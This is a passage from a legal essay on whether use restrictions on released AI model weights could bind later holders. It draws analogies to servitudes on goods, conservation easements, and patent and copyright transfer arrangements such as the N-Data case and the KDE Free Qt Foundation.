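Manufacturers with a patent or copyright had a more promising argument, because those rights bind everyone. In *Bobbs-Merrill Co. v. Straus* (1908), a publisher printed a notice in its books that the price was one dollar and that selling for less would infringe its copyright. The Supreme Court rejected this claim, holding that once the publisher sold a copy, it had used up its right to control later sales of that copy. Lawyers call this exhaustion, or the first-sale rule.

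Patent law took longer to settle. By 1912 Lurton, who had ruled against Hartman, was on the Supreme Court, and in *Henry v. A.B. Dick Co.* he upheld a notice on a copying machine that required owners to use only the manufacturer's ink and supplies. He thought a patent allowed restrictions that the common law of goods did not. The Court overruled that decision five years later. In 1992 the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, partly revived the idea in a case about a medical device labeled for single use. It thought such a restriction could bind a buyer who had notice of it, unless the restriction violated antitrust law or amounted to patent misuse.

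The Supreme Court ended that revival in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017). Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and return the empties only to Lexmark. Impression Products bought used cartridges from those customers, then refilled and resold them. The Court held that Lexmark's patent rights in each cartridge ended when it sold the cartridge, regardless of what the customer had agreed to or what Impression knew. Lexmark might still sue its customers for breach of contract, but it had no contract with Impression. Chief Justice John Roberts compared Impression to a shop that repairs and resells used cars, which could hardly operate if the maker of every part could sue over the resale.

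Exhaustion is less of an obstacle for A than it first appears, because it frees only the particular article that the owner sold. The buyer of a *Bobbs-Merrill* book could resell it at any price but could not print more copies, whereas everyone who downloads or republishes a model makes a new copy. Van Houweling points out that courts have long treated people who need permission to reproduce something differently from people who just buy it. In *United States v. General Electric Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court allowed a patent owner to control the prices charged by a licensed manufacturer. A manufacturer has to read its license because it could not lawfully make the product without one, whereas a shopper probably looks only at the product.

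A manufacturer's customer can also be liable when the manufacturer exceeds its license. In *General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric* (1938), a company licensed to make amplifiers only for radio sold some for use in movie theaters. The buyer knew that the license did not permit this, and the Court held that the buyer had infringed the patents too. *Lexmark* preserved this result because the patent owner had never authorized the sale. If A owned a copyright or patent covering its weights, it could make a similar argument against C and anyone who knowingly took a copy from C. Without such a right, A can rely only on the ordinary law of goods.

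### Should the law treat goods like land?

Van Houweling groups the objections to servitudes into three types: the burden of finding and understanding them, past owners' control over future use, and harm to outsiders.

The first objection is stronger for goods than for land, even when a label gives notice. A family buying a house can pay a lawyer to read the deed, but that wouldn't be sensible for someone buying a record player. In 1917 the Supreme Court refused to enforce a price restriction on record players partly because "not one purchaser in many would read such a notice". If buyers did read every notice, trade in cheap goods would slow down.

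Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith, in *Optimal Standardization in the Law of Property* (2000), argue that unusual property rights burden even people who never buy the items those rights attach to. If a watch's owner could sell the right to use it on Mondays as a property right, every buyer of a secondhand watch would have to check whether someone else held such a right. The seller would not have to do that checking and so would have little reason to consider it. Merrill and Smith use this to explain why the law recognizes only a short, closed list of property forms, although they accept that a good public register reduces the need for such a list. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, Christina Mulligan uses the same burden to defend the different treatment of land and goods.

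The second objection, control by the past, seems less serious for goods because they wear out, but a restriction can quickly become a nuisance. Van Houweling gives the example of a printer that its owner may use only with new ink cartridges, even as recycled ones improve.

She found an even better example in Wikipedia. In 2001, its founders chose a license the Free Software Foundation had written for software manuals, because nothing more suitable existed. The license required anyone who modified an article to keep the same terms. When Creative Commons later published licenses that fit an encyclopedia better, Wikipedia could not simply switch, because more than 75,000 people, many anonymous, had contributed articles on the old terms. It also could not share text with Wikitravel, a travel guide whose own license also required modified text to keep its terms. Wikipedia was eventually able to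 switch only because its license allowed the use of later versions, and the Foundation agreed to write one that permitted the change.

The third objection is that restrictions can harm people outside the transaction. Minimum prices hurt shoppers. Racial covenants on houses shut out Black families in much of the United States until 1948, when the Supreme Court barred courts from enforcing them. Software licenses can keep outsiders uninformed. Network Associates, for example, once forbade users of its McAfee antivirus program to publish reviews or test results without its permission. A private contract can do the same kinds of damage, but a restriction that follows the asset reaches more people and lasts longer.

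Glen Robinson defended servitudes on goods in *Personal Property Servitudes* (2004), mainly on the ground of freedom of contract. He saw little reason for courts to interfere with a restriction that a seller and buyer had agreed to and that the next buyer knew about when deciding what to pay. He thought requiring specific notice would solve the information problem, that most goods would wear out before their restrictions did much harm, and that antitrust law could deal with threats to competition. He also found it odd to prohibit these restrictions on ordinary goods when copyright already allowed much the same for software.

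Robinson is persuasive about expensive equipment that passes between companies with lawyers, but less so about cheap goods, because his solution depends on people reading notices. Antitrust law also doesn't help a buyer who cannot discover a restriction or an owner stuck with an outdated one.

### Restrictions that enter through contract

D'Onfro argues that American courts have started to allow servitudes on goods without noticing. Her main evidence is a series of lawsuits over roofing shingles made by Tamko. The shingles' wrapper carries a "limited warranty" that limits damages and sends disputes to private arbitration instead of court. The terms purport to cover whoever owns the building when the shingles are installed and, in some circumstances, people who buy it later. The homeowner usually never sees them, because the roofer throws the wrapper away. When the roof fails years later and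 the homeowner sues, Tamko asks the judge to send the case to arbitration.

Tamko has often succeeded in binding building owners to its shingle terms. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit held that homeowners who authorized a roofer to buy shingles had also authorized the roofer to accept the terms that came with them. In a North Carolina case, Tamko had molded a notice into each shingle, and the court used similar reasoning to enforce the terms against a homeowner who knew nothing about them. A federal court in Kentucky went further, holding that the warranty bound a company because the warranty applied to the building's "owner" and the company owned the building. D'Onfro objects that this reasoning would let anyone create obligations for strangers by writing them down.

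Other courts refused. In 2019 the Oklahoma Supreme Court held that hiring a roofer does not give the roofer authority to waive the homeowner's right to a jury. Tamko also tried to enforce its terms against a couple who had bought their house in a foreclosure sale and faced a bill of nearly $90,000 for a new roof, but failed because it could not produce an authenticated copy of the agreement.

D'Onfro objects that contracts are being used to impose property-like restrictions without property law's safeguards. A restriction on land has to satisfy requirements such as notice through public records, whereas Tamko only had to print its terms on a wrapper. The homeowners' lawyers never raised the old rule against servitudes on goods, so the judges never considered it. If every maker of building parts did what Tamko did, buying a house would mean entering into contracts with hundreds of manufacturers.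 She wants courts to go back to rejecting such restrictions on goods or, failing that, to test them at least as strictly as restrictions on land.

The Kentucky decision supports D'Onfro's description well. The Eleventh Circuit's is weaker evidence, because the homeowners had chosen the roofer, and contracting through an agent is old and ordinary. All of the disputes also concerned arbitration, which federal law strongly favors. She thinks they shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but a judge who readily sends a roof dispute to arbitration might still hesitate to enforce a ban on certain uses of the roof.

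The agency argument would help A if D had hired a consultant who downloaded the model from A's page and clicked to accept the license, because D would then probably have accepted it too. But C got the model for its own purposes, before D was involved. Treating C as D's agent would be even harder to justify than the argument Lurton rejected in *Hartman*, when he said that calling a buyer an agent "is to juggle with words".

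### Applying the land requirements to weights

If a court treated A's license like the promise about Leicester Square, A could easily show intent, because the license requires every recipient to pass the terms on. The weapons ban would satisfy the touch and concern requirement, because it limits what people do with the model. A duty to test the model or install corrections would fail in any court that followed the English rule that duties to act don't bind later owners.

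It is less clear what property the restriction would benefit. Tulk still owned houses on the square, and a building in the garden would have made them less valuable. A gave its model away and has no neighboring property to protect. A could point to its reputation, as the Academy did, and argue that an attack planned with its model would damage its name. But C can publish the model under another name, and then the public may never connect it with A. Cottenham's argument about price is weak here too, because B received the model free and got no discount for accepting the restriction.

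Notice is harder still, because C could leave out the license file, and these files often go missing as people copy and modify models. Van Houweling observes that a notice can be easier to attach to a digital file than to a physical product, because the file has room for pages of text. But even the notice on Tamko's molded shingles was more secure, since a roofer could not remove it without damaging the product.

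No public registry lets people look up the restrictions on a model as land records do for buyers of land, and building one would be difficult. A land search starts from a parcel with fixed boundaries. A registry could identify a model by a fingerprint calculated from its file, but changing a single weight changes an ordinary fingerprint, so B's fine-tuned version would not match A's entry. Someone would have to show in another way that B's version came from A's model, and C would have no incentive to help.

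Copying also causes a problem that Hartman and Lexmark did not face, because they had once owned every bottle and cartridge they wanted to control. D's copy of the model is a pattern on D's own disk, which A never owned. A would be asking the court to attach a burden to D's property because of the information stored on it. That is much closer to copyright than to the law of goods, and it again raises the doubt about whether A owns anything in the weights.

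Van Houweling's treatment of software licenses leads to a similar result. She is more comfortable with the GPL and Creative Commons licenses than with Microsoft's license for Windows Vista. The first two mostly attach conditions to copying and adapting, which already require permission, so they add little to what a careful user has to investigate. Microsoft restricted things that copyright law leaves people free to do, including some kinds of reverse engineering. Robinson saw no difference because he thought all these licenses create servitudes. If the weights were copyrighted, A's pass-on clause would fare better than its weapons ban under Van Houweling's approach, as it would under *MDY*, the case about game bots. Without copyright, both would limit things that anyone was otherwise free to do.

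### Does a safety purpose answer the objections?

It answers part of the third one. Hartman's minimum prices harmed people outside the deal, whereas a ban on weapons work protects them. Those people have no say when B and C exchange a model, so harm to them is a reason to make the restriction follow the asset. A judge could accept this without allowing manufacturers to fix prices.

D'Onfro acknowledges that some restrictions on goods have decent purposes, such as an animal rescue's rule that adopters not give a dog to an unvetted home. But she warns that anticompetitive reasons often accompany the good ones, and model licenses give her some support. A developer can ban both malware and the training of competing models in the same license. It could also forbid people to publish a model's flaws, as Network Associates did with its antivirus program, and call this a safety measure. Henderson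 and Lemley argue that restrictive terms discourage good-faith research, and they would rather have legislatures than companies decide which uses to forbid. A court that made an exception for safety would therefore need to examine the effect of each term separately.

A safety purpose does not make a restriction any easier to find out about. D may need no notice that it should not help terrorists build weapons, since everybody knows that, but a servitude adds little for uses that bad because a criminal law can bind everyone directly. A servitude would matter more for restrictions that go beyond the general law, such as BigScience's ban on medical advice or Meta's ban on operating critical infrastructure. A well-meaning hospital or power company could not guess those rules without being told.

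The problem of the future may be worse for safety terms than for most others. A developer bases its restrictions on what it knows about a model at release, and that knowledge soon goes out of date. A ban may block a use that turns out to be safe, or miss a danger nobody foresaw. Someone who combines several models could face Wikipedia's difficulty, bound by restrictions from developers that have closed or cannot be found. Courts can end obsolete restrictions on land, and restrictions that run with models would need a similar remedy, perhaps an expiry date or a body with the power to revise the terms.

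### What this means for B, C and D

A does not need a servitude to bind B, because B agreed to the license. A servitude might still give A a better remedy, since courts commonly enforce servitudes by ordering violators to stop, whereas a breach of contract may lead only to damages.

C is in much the same position as the discount seller in *Hartman*, unless downloading the model from B counted as accepting A's license. C ignored a restriction that it knew about or could have read, but under the general rule for goods, that notice would not bind C. In California, A could cite *Nadell* and the Oscar case and argue that its restriction is reasonable, that C had notice, and that misuse would harm A's reputation. But both cases concerned physical objects, so A would be asking the court to extend an already rare exception to information that A may not own.

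D has a better defense than C because it had no notice when it got the model. A later letter from A wouldn't change that, since the land rule depends on what someone knew when they acquired the property. A could reply that equity traditionally protects innocent people who paid for property, and D paid nothing. That argument would fail against a company that bought the model from C in good faith. Land law generally also protects people who buy from an innocent buyer, even if they know about the old restriction. If courts applied the same rule to models, one good-faith purchase could free every later copy in that branch from the restriction, including a copy for someone who had read A's license and wanted the model for weapons work.

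## Conservation easements: permanent restrictions held by an outside body

Tulk could enforce the promise about Leicester Square because he still owned houses around the garden. A rancher who wants to prevent building on her land forever may have no neighbor with that kind of stake, and she loses control of the land when she sells it or dies. A conservation easement lets her give a charity or public agency the right to enforce the restriction, which it keeps no matter who owns the ranch later.

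### How an owner makes one

A rancher creates a conservation easement by signing a deed that gives a land trust, a charity that protects land, the right to block certain uses of the ranch, such as mining it or dividing it into building lots. She still owns the ranch and can graze cattle on it, sell it or leave it to her children. The land trust can't use the ranch itself. It files the deed in the public land records, where a buyer's title search should find it. Kazer, Rissman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Managing Landowner Succession on Conservation Easements* that heirs, friends and unrelated buyers all have to follow the easement once they own the land.

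Setting up a conservation easement takes much longer than clicking to accept a license. The Wyoming Stock Growers Land Trust's *Landowner Information Packet* (2023) gives a timeline of three to four years for an easement that the owner sells rather than donates. During that time, specialists record the condition of the land, appraise it, and assess the minerals underneath. If the land is mortgaged, the lender may have to agree that the easement takes priority over the mortgage, because a foreclosure could otherwise extinguish the easement.

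### Why it took a statute

The English rule required a restriction to benefit neighboring land. A land trust a hundred miles away would not meet this requirement, because it owns no land that the restriction makes more valuable. The rule also helped landowners who wanted to buy a release, since they could find a neighbor but might never trace a distant holder.

In 1981 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the US states, published the Uniform Conservation Easement Act. *The Uniform Conservation Easement Act* (Burnett, 2013), a memoir by a member of the drafting committee, describes the act's purpose as relatively narrow: to remove the common law's obstacles to such easements. Under the act, an easement is valid even if it benefits no neighboring land and the holder has no privity with the current owner. It can also impose duties to act, such as requiring every later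 owner of a historic house to keep the front in repair.

Under the act, only a public body, or a charity whose purposes include protecting land or historic places, can hold a conservation easement. A supermarket chain therefore can't use the act to stop rivals from building on a site it sells, and Hartman, the medicine maker, would not have qualified either.

The owner may also name a backup enforcer in the deed. The backup must be a body eligible to be a holder, and it can sue if the holder doesn't. According to *Third Party Enforcement of Conservation Easements* (Jay, 2005), the drafters included this right to help enforce easements in the public interest. Tennessee's statute, in a section titled *Enforcement*, also lets the state attorney general sue if the holder no longer exists and the deed names no backup.

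### The tax deduction

The Uniform Act allows an easement to last for any period, but a landowner who wants the federal income tax deduction must make it permanent. If the ranch is worth $5 million without the easement and $3 million with it, the owner who donates the easement can generally treat the $2 million difference as a charitable gift, subject to annual limits. According to *What Is a Conservation Easement?*, Congress has added to the tax benefits several times.

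Tax regulations also require the holder to have the commitment and resources to enforce the easement. If unexpected changes make conservation on the land impossible or impractical, only a court can end the easement. When the owner then sells the land, the holder must receive a share of the proceeds to spend on conservation elsewhere.

The deduction helps explain why so many owners accept a restriction that lowers their land's value. It also means taxpayers help pay for restrictions that no public process has approved. The Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Private Conservation Easements* (2009) raises this concern, among others.

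### How much land easements cover

US land trusts held easements on about 20.2 million acres at the end of 2020, roughly the area of South Carolina, according to the Land Trust Alliance's *Gaining Ground*. In 2010 they held easements on 12.8 million. The Alliance, a national association of land trusts, takes these figures from its census, in which land trusts report their own holdings. For the 2015 census, it contacted about 1,900 organizations and more than 740 replied, according to its announcement *56 Million Acres Voluntarily Conserved in America, National Land Trust Census Reveals* (2016). The announcement put the total land protected by land trusts, through easements or otherwise, at 56 million acres. The Alliance now gives 54.9 million for the same year, so the totals are approximate.

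More than 400 organizations took part in the latest census. The Land Trust Alliance's *About the Census* said the results were due in fall 2026, but they do not appear to be out as of early December.

### Inspection and its cost

Enforcement starts with a baseline report, which describes the land as it is when the easement begins, in words, maps and photographs. If a barn appears ten years later, the land trust can show that it wasn't there before. The Land Trust Alliance's *Stewardship Compiled Guidance* (2022) tells land trusts to document significant later changes too.

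Someone from the land trust should then visit every year. Utah's statute (Utah Legislature, 1985) lets the holder enter the property at reasonable times to check compliance, and seek damages as well as a court order. In practice, holders fall behind on visits. The Maryland Environmental Trust (2025), the state's own land trust, looks after 1,341 easement interests and counted 849 monitoring reports for the fiscal year. It also had satellite images checked for 255 easements. Kazer and colleagues observe that many holders depend on owners' voluntary compliance because they are short of staff and time.

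Neighbors help land trusts detect violations. *Land trust defense and enforcement of conserved areas* (Rissman and Butsic, 2010) describes a land trust whose steward checked its forest for trespassers every Thursday. One Friday, a friend told him that workers were moving rocks near the property. The land trust's lawyer asked a court for an order the same day, and the judge found that some of the digging was trespass.

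Land trusts need a permanent source of money for inspections and lawyers, so many ask for a contribution to a stewardship fund when they accept an easement. In 2013 land trusts began insuring one another through Terrafirma, a member-owned company. The Land Trust Alliance's *New Conservation Liability Insurance Protects Millions of Acres in 46 States* announced that Terrafirma would cover more than 20,000 properties. By then the most expensive land trust lawsuit had cost over $1.5 million, far more than most land trusts had in reserve.

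### How often owners break the rules

Rissman and Butsic drew on a telephone survey from the summer of 2008. It covered a random sample of 311 Alliance members, of which 205 responded. Nearly half had faced at least one violation or legal challenge, either on land they owned or on land under easement. Only 23 had faced one that cost more than $5,000, not counting staff time. Those 23 reported 43 such disputes, at an average cost of $37,700. They said they had won 14, settled 21 and lost one, with 11 unresolved. (These outcomes add up to more than 43, perhaps because some disputes had more than one part.)

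Of the 43 disputes, 25 concerned easements, and in 16 of those the owner was not the person who had made the original agreement. An easement still binds such an owner, which a contract would not have done.

According to the Land Trust Alliance's *2025 Trends Briefing* (2025), the insurer Terrafirma paid over $9.2 million toward more than 350 disputes between March 2013 and October 2025, and lost about one percent of its cases. Later owners were the opposing party in 47 percent of covered claims, trespassers and other outsiders in 39 percent, and the original owners in 14 percent. One owner argued unsuccessfully that a 2,500-seat amphitheater was agricultural because each performance would include a thirty-second mention of agriculture.

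The Land Trust Alliance's *Tips from Terrafirma* (2025) counts more than 3,400 claims in thirteen years, about ten times the number of disputes that Terrafirma has paid to support. Claims rose from 1.9 per thousand insured properties in 2013 to 16.7 in 2024. Owners may be behaving worse, as the Alliance believes, but Terrafirma also requires land trusts to report possible problems at the first sign, so some of the increase may be better reporting.

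A one percent loss rate suggests that courts generally uphold easements when a holder with money goes to court, but it is weak evidence about the cases that holders never bring. In the 2008 survey, 64 percent of land trusts had no stewardship endowment, and about a quarter of those that had faced a challenge would have considered legal action at least once with more funding. A staff member told Rissman and Butsic that "often non-enforcement is the answer you come up with." Both sources necessarily omit violations that nobody noticed.

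### How easements weaken

An owner who dislikes an easement can ask the holder to amend it. Many amendments are sensible, and some protect more land than before. A Land Trust Alliance article points out that the original owners and land trusts can make mistakes, and that nature can transform a landscape. But the owner and holder may both want to avoid a fight, and the public, for whose benefit the easement exists, takes no part in the negotiation. Tax filings provide some outside check, because US charities must report each year how many easements they changed, transferred or ended. *Results of the Land Trust Alliance Research and Survey on Easement Modification* (Bates 2017) used those filings alongside a survey of more than 800 land trusts.

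An owner can also look for a friendlier holder. Rissman and Butsic describe a wealthy landowner whose requests a local land trust had begun to resist. The easement ended up with another organization that the landowner thought more lenient. The owner of a nearby ranch heard about this and asked the land trust to let him greatly expand his house, a change worth over $1 million to him. When it refused, he asked it to transfer his easement too. It refused again, but by then it had spent $15,000 on requests about the ranch, including a session in which a psychologist taught the board how to handle aggressive landowners.

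Neglect is probably more common than such maneuvering. The 2025 briefing describes a land trust whose undertrained staff failed to notice extra houses on protected land. The trust reported them two years late, Terrafirma refused to pay, and the trust had to fund major litigation itself. Terrafirma denies about 30 percent of the claims it reviews, and most denials involve old problems nobody had dealt with. When a weak land trust merges with a stronger one, the stronger one inherits the weak one's missing baseline reports and overdue inspections.

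Finally, a court may end an easement when conditions have changed so much that it no longer serves its purpose. A Wyoming county tried to end one without going to court.

### *Hicks v. Dowd*

The Wyoming Supreme Court's *Hicks v. Dowd* (2007) concerned Meadowood Ranch, about 1,043 acres in Johnson County. In 1993 its owner, a partnership, gave the county an easement meant to preserve the ranch's scenery, wildlife and farming forever. The deed banned removing minerals. It also gave the county one acre of the ranch, probably so that the restriction would benefit neighboring land, since Wyoming did not adopt the Uniform Act until 2005. The county commissioners later put the acre in a Scenic Preserve Trust, of which they were the trustees.

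Fred and Linda Dowd bought the ranch in 1999, subject to the easement. But a company owned minerals underneath it and in 2001 was planning to extract methane from the coal. The Dowds argued that nobody could have foreseen or prevented the drilling and that it was inconsistent with the easement. In August 2002 the commissioners agreed, signed the acre and the easement over to the Dowds, and declared the easement extinguished. The Dowds promised to cover the county's legal liability.

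Robert Hicks, a county resident who owned the local newspaper, sued. He argued that the county held the easement in trust for the public, so only a court could end it, and only if its purpose had become impossible or impractical to achieve. According to *Could Coalbed Methane Be the Death of Conservation Easements?*, he also argued that the drilling structures affected only 0.1 percent of the ranch.

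The trial court first ruled that Hicks could sue because the easement existed to benefit Wyoming's citizens. It ordered the parties to notify the state attorney general, who saw no need to join because lawyers in the case were already representing the public's interests. The trial court then dismissed the remaining claims on a procedural ground. In 2007 the Wyoming Supreme Court upheld the dismissal, but on the ground that Hicks had no standing, meaning no legal right to bring the case. The creator of a charitable trust, the attorney general or a beneficiary with a special interest could sue, but Hicks benefited only as every other member of the public did.

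The judges worried that trustees would face needless lawsuits if anyone in a large and shifting public could sue them. Vizio made a similar complaint about its customers. A New Hampshire court gave a more practical reason in 2009, when it rejected a neighbor's attempt to enforce an easement. It said few owners would grant an easement if all their present and future neighbors could interpret and enforce it.

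The Wyoming Supreme Court noted that the attorney general could reconsider. In July 2008 the attorney general sued, and a settlement in February 2010 voided the county's transfer of the easement, seven and a half years after the commissioners approved it. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the county needed a judge's permission.

The easement survived, but only after a newspaper owner had spent years on a lawsuit he had no right to bring. The holder and the landowner had both wanted to end it, and the one official who could object had not intervened. If the 1993 deed had named a backup enforcer, that enforcer might have stopped the transfer much sooner. Stopping the drilling would have been harder, because the partnership could restrict only the rights it owned, and someone else owned the minerals.

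### Should anyone be able to restrict land forever?

In *Perpetual Restrictions on Land and the Problem of the Future* (2002), the law professor Julia Mahoney objected that conservation easements impose the present generation's preferences on later ones. People today can't know what their descendants will need or what scientists will learn about which land is worth protecting, yet easements are designed to be hard to undo. D'Onfro cites the article and fears that people could restrict how future generations use personal property in the same way if courts allowed servitudes on goods.

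Politicians in several states have taken up parts of this complaint. In the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Private Lands Are the Next Battleground in State Conservation Policy*, one opponent says that nobody wants to buy land with a perpetual easement, and others warn of housing shortages and lost tax revenue.

The main reply is that development also binds the future, often more firmly. A court can end an easement, and a government can usually take the land for a public purpose, but nobody can easily turn a housing estate back into prairie. *Gaining Ground* puts the land lost to development between 2012 and 2017 at more than 2.6 million acres. This reply is strong for a rare wetland but weaker for an ordinary field beside a growing city, where later residents may need houses and the first owner may have granted the easement more to lower a tax bill than to protect anything special about the field.

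Nobody can undo the publication of model weights, but A's ban on weapons work is easier to reverse, since A can release the same model again without it. Mahoney's objection would apply more strongly if A had disappeared and nobody else had the power to lift or revise the restriction. Even then, most models go out of date within a few years, whereas a field may be useful for centuries.

### What model weights lack

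Even if A found a charity willing to act as holder, that charity would have much less to work with than a land trust does.

A ranch has a fixed location, which determines whose law applies, which court can hear a dispute and which office keeps the deed. D's copy of the weights may be in another country, and D can move it in minutes.

The ranch also has one current owner, or a small group of owners, so an order against them protects all of it, while an order against D covers only D's copy. Land trusts already struggle to visit the land they protect, and Terrafirma started with only about 20,000 properties, whereas people can download a popular model millions of times in a month.

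Land records have gaps. The Connecticut Council on Environmental Quality's *2025 CEQ Annual Report* (2025) reports that easements are very difficult to track and that the state has no central account of privately preserved land. But a land buyer needs the records for only one parcel and knows which parcel it is, whereas D may not even know that the model came from A.

An inspector can walk across a ranch, and a satellite can photograph it without anyone's permission, but misuse of a model on a private computer can't be seen from outside. A license could give A's charity a right to inspect, but the charity would first have to find the computer, and D never accepted the license. Checking a company that offers the model to the public would be easier, because an inspector could at least send the model test questions.

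Finally, no easement statute covers weights. The Uniform Act applies to real property, so a court would probably treat A's restriction as an attempt to bind later owners of goods or information. A legislature could pass a similar act for models, but removing the common law's obstacles would not be enough. The owner of Meadowood Ranch held title to the land and gave away part of that title. A may own no right in the weights to give, so the legislature would have to create one.

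## How an obligation can bind whoever buys the weights from the developer

A's license does not restrict A, or E once E buys A's rights, because an owner needs no permission to use its own work.

Companies that publish their own programs under the GPL often rely on this freedom. According to the GNU Project's *When a Company Asks For Your Copyright*, a copyright holder can distribute the same code under several licenses at once. Some companies sell customers permission to put the code into closed products, which is called selling exceptions. Similarly, A could publish its model with a ban on weapons work and sell an arms manufacturer a license without the ban.

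The owner's freedom covers only what it owns. If a company adopts B's improvement to its GPL program, it can't sell exceptions to the GPL that cover B's code unless B agrees. The GNU Project advises major contributors to insist on terms that keep the code free. But A probably trained its model without outside contributors who could make such demands.

### What E inherits

E does inherit the permissions A has already given. The Copyright Act, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Ownership and Transfer* reproduces, protects an existing nonexclusive license when the copyright changes hands, provided that the owner or its agent signed a written document showing the license. B can therefore keep using the model on A's terms, even if E would rather charge for it. (A license posted on a web page may carry no signature, which gives E something to argue about.)

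The usual explanation is that nobody can sell more than they own. Once A has given B permission, A's copyright no longer includes the power to stop B, so E doesn't acquire that power. This protects B from E, but not the people A's safety terms were meant to protect. It also doesn't explain why E should have to keep A's other promises.

The Federal Circuit applied this limit against Wells Fargo in *DataTreasury Corp. v. Wells Fargo & Company* (2008). One of the bank's subsidiaries had licensed a check-clearing patent from WMR. Their agreement contained an arbitration clause and said it bound the parties' successors. In February 2006 WMR transferred that patent and three others to DataTreasury, which sued Wells Fargo for infringement the same month. The bank argued that DataTreasury had to arbitrate because the clause "runs with the patent".

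The judges accepted that a buyer takes a patent subject to existing encumbrances. But the encumbrances in the earlier cases concerned the right to use the invention, whereas arbitration was a procedural matter, and DataTreasury had never agreed to it. The clause about successors didn't bind DataTreasury either, because the trial court had found that it was not a successor in the relevant sense.

Courts treat arbitration as a matter of consent, so a safety promise might be slightly more likely than an arbitration clause to bind a buyer. Still, if A had promised B to test every new version of the model, that promise would look more like the arbitration clause than like B's permission to use the model. Law360 (2020) advises patent sellers to work out which obligations follow the patent automatically and which they must impose on the buyer by contract.

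The result also depends on whether E buys A's assets or its shares. If E buys the shares, A still exists and still owes whatever it promised. E then controls A and can decide whether A keeps its promises, but anyone who has a contract with A can still sue it for breach.

### Promises that followed patents

Standards bodies have dealt with this problem for decades. A technical standard lets products from different manufacturers work together, but following it may require using somebody's patent. Once manufacturers have built their products around the standard, the patent owner could demand a very high price. Standards bodies therefore ask patent owners to promise reasonable terms in advance, and they need the promise to survive a sale of the patent.

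In 1994 National Semiconductor made such a promise to the IEEE, an engineering organization that was developing a standard for Ethernet networks. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC 2008), National offered to license its NWay technology to any manufacturer for a single payment of $1,000 if the IEEE adopted it, and the IEEE did. The patents eventually reached Negotiated Data Solutions (N-Data), which the FTC accused of demanding higher royalties.

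N-Data had made no promise to the manufacturers, but the FTC didn't need a contract because it relied on a law against unfair methods of competition. The majority argued in *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2008) that N-Data had gone back on an earlier commitment and so raised the price of a technology that almost every American computer owner used.

N-Data settled, and the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2008) required it to honor licensing promises that earlier owners had made about adopted standards, and to offer manufacturers a license before suing them over the NWay patents. For twenty years, N-Data could sell those patents only as a complete set, to one buyer that agreed in writing to follow the order. It also had to send the FTC the sale agreement thirty days before the sale.

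These terms would suit a safety obligation well, but the legal theory is less promising. N-Data didn't admit breaking the law, no court reviewed the FTC's argument, and the agency's chairman dissented. The majority was also concerned about prices, which may not rise if E drops A's ban on weapons work. A regulator would have a better case if E kept advertising A's safety promises after abandoning them, because that could deceive customers.

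The rules of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI, 2022) treat a promise to license a patent on fair terms as an encumbrance that binds every later owner. Because courts in some countries may disagree, the rules also require sellers to put the promise in the sale contract and make buyers do the same when they resell. The National Academies quote European Union guidelines that recommend a similar clause.

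This is a pass-on clause, but it should work better than the one in A's license because a patent has a single chain of owners and lawyers usually write the contract for each sale. Sellers can still fail to pass on the whole obligation, or be accused of failing to. In an English case published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, Samsung alleged that Ericsson had sold patents without fully transferring to the buyer the promise it had made to ETSI.

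A safety restriction on E differs from these patent promises. National promised to let other people use its invention, which reduced its power to exclude them, whereas A wants to stop E, the next owner, from using the model in certain ways. Copyright gives owners the power to exclude others, but their freedom to use their own work doesn't come from copyright. To limit E through copyright, A therefore has to give someone other than E some of the power to exclude.

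### How Qt's obligations survived three changes of owner

Qt is a toolkit for building the windows, menus and buttons of computer programs. The developers of KDE, a free desktop for Linux, depended on it, but the company Trolltech owned it. Qt's *Why do you have an agreement with KDE about your licensing* explains that KDE wanted Qt to stay available under suitable open source terms even if Trolltech went bankrupt or another company bought it. In 1998, Trolltech and KDE's legal association created the KDE Free Qt Foundation to ensure this.

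Under the KDE Free Qt Foundation's current *Software License Agreement* (2015), Qt's owner gives the Foundation a permanent, irrevocable license to publish the free edition of Qt, including future releases, under the BSD license, which lets anyone use the code even in closed products. The Foundation normally can't use this right unless the owner neglects the free edition, for example by going twelve months without an important free release. The Foundation must then give three months' notice, and the owner can prevent publication by fixing the problem in that time.

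The threat is serious because Qt's owner makes money by selling licenses to companies that want to keep their own code closed, and a BSD release would give those companies the same code for free. The Foundation already has permission to publish, so it may not need to go to court. If the owner obstructs the release, the agreement lets the Foundation seek a court order, and the owner has conceded that money would be an inadequate remedy.

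Nokia bought Trolltech and later sold Qt to Digia, which transferred it to The Qt Company, now Qt Group. Each new owner accepted the obligations. KDE reports that Digia signed a letter of commitment when it bought Qt in September 2012 and a full agreement the following April. Under the 2015 agreement, the owner may not transfer copyrights in a way that would defeat the Foundation's rights unless the buyer signs first. Nokia and Digia also remain responsible for obligations that later owners can't fulfill, so a seller has reason to care whether its buyer complies.

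KDE's history of the Foundation mentions five agreements but no occasion when the Foundation used its power to publish Qt under the BSD license. The threat may have been enough, although Qt's owners also had commercial reasons to keep a free edition. During a dispute around the start of the coronavirus pandemic, *QT, KDE and Corona (maybe)*, by the legal institute ifrOSS, concluded that the agreement gave KDE a very strong negotiating position. KDE says the agreements would also survive an owner's bankruptcy, but this has not been tested.

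A safety body can copy the rules about sales, but not the remedy. The Foundation can punish a restrictive owner by giving the code away, but publishing a dangerous model would increase the danger. A safety body would instead need the power to withdraw permission, which requires it to own something.

### Giving a copyright to a body that makes promises in return

Contributors have transferred the copyrights in many programs to the Free Software Foundation. The GNU Project's *Why the FSF Gets Copyright Assignments from Contributors* explains that owning the copyrights lets the Foundation enforce the licenses itself.

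*Licensing Model* (Taylor, 2003) reproduces a typical contract, in which a contributor transfers the copyright in their changes to a program to the Foundation and gets back a permanent license to use those changes as they see fit. The Foundation also promises that whenever it or its successors distribute the work, they will let recipients share it on the same terms. A contributor can therefore give up ownership without giving the Foundation complete freedom over the work. But *DataTreasury* suggests that the word "successors" might not be enough to bind a buyer if the Foundation sold the copyrights.

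The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Fiduciary Licence Agreement (FLA)* contains a stronger safeguard. Contributors transfer their exclusive rights to a trustee and receive a broad license back. If the trustee acts against the principles of free software, the rights return to the contributors.

### An independent holder for model weights

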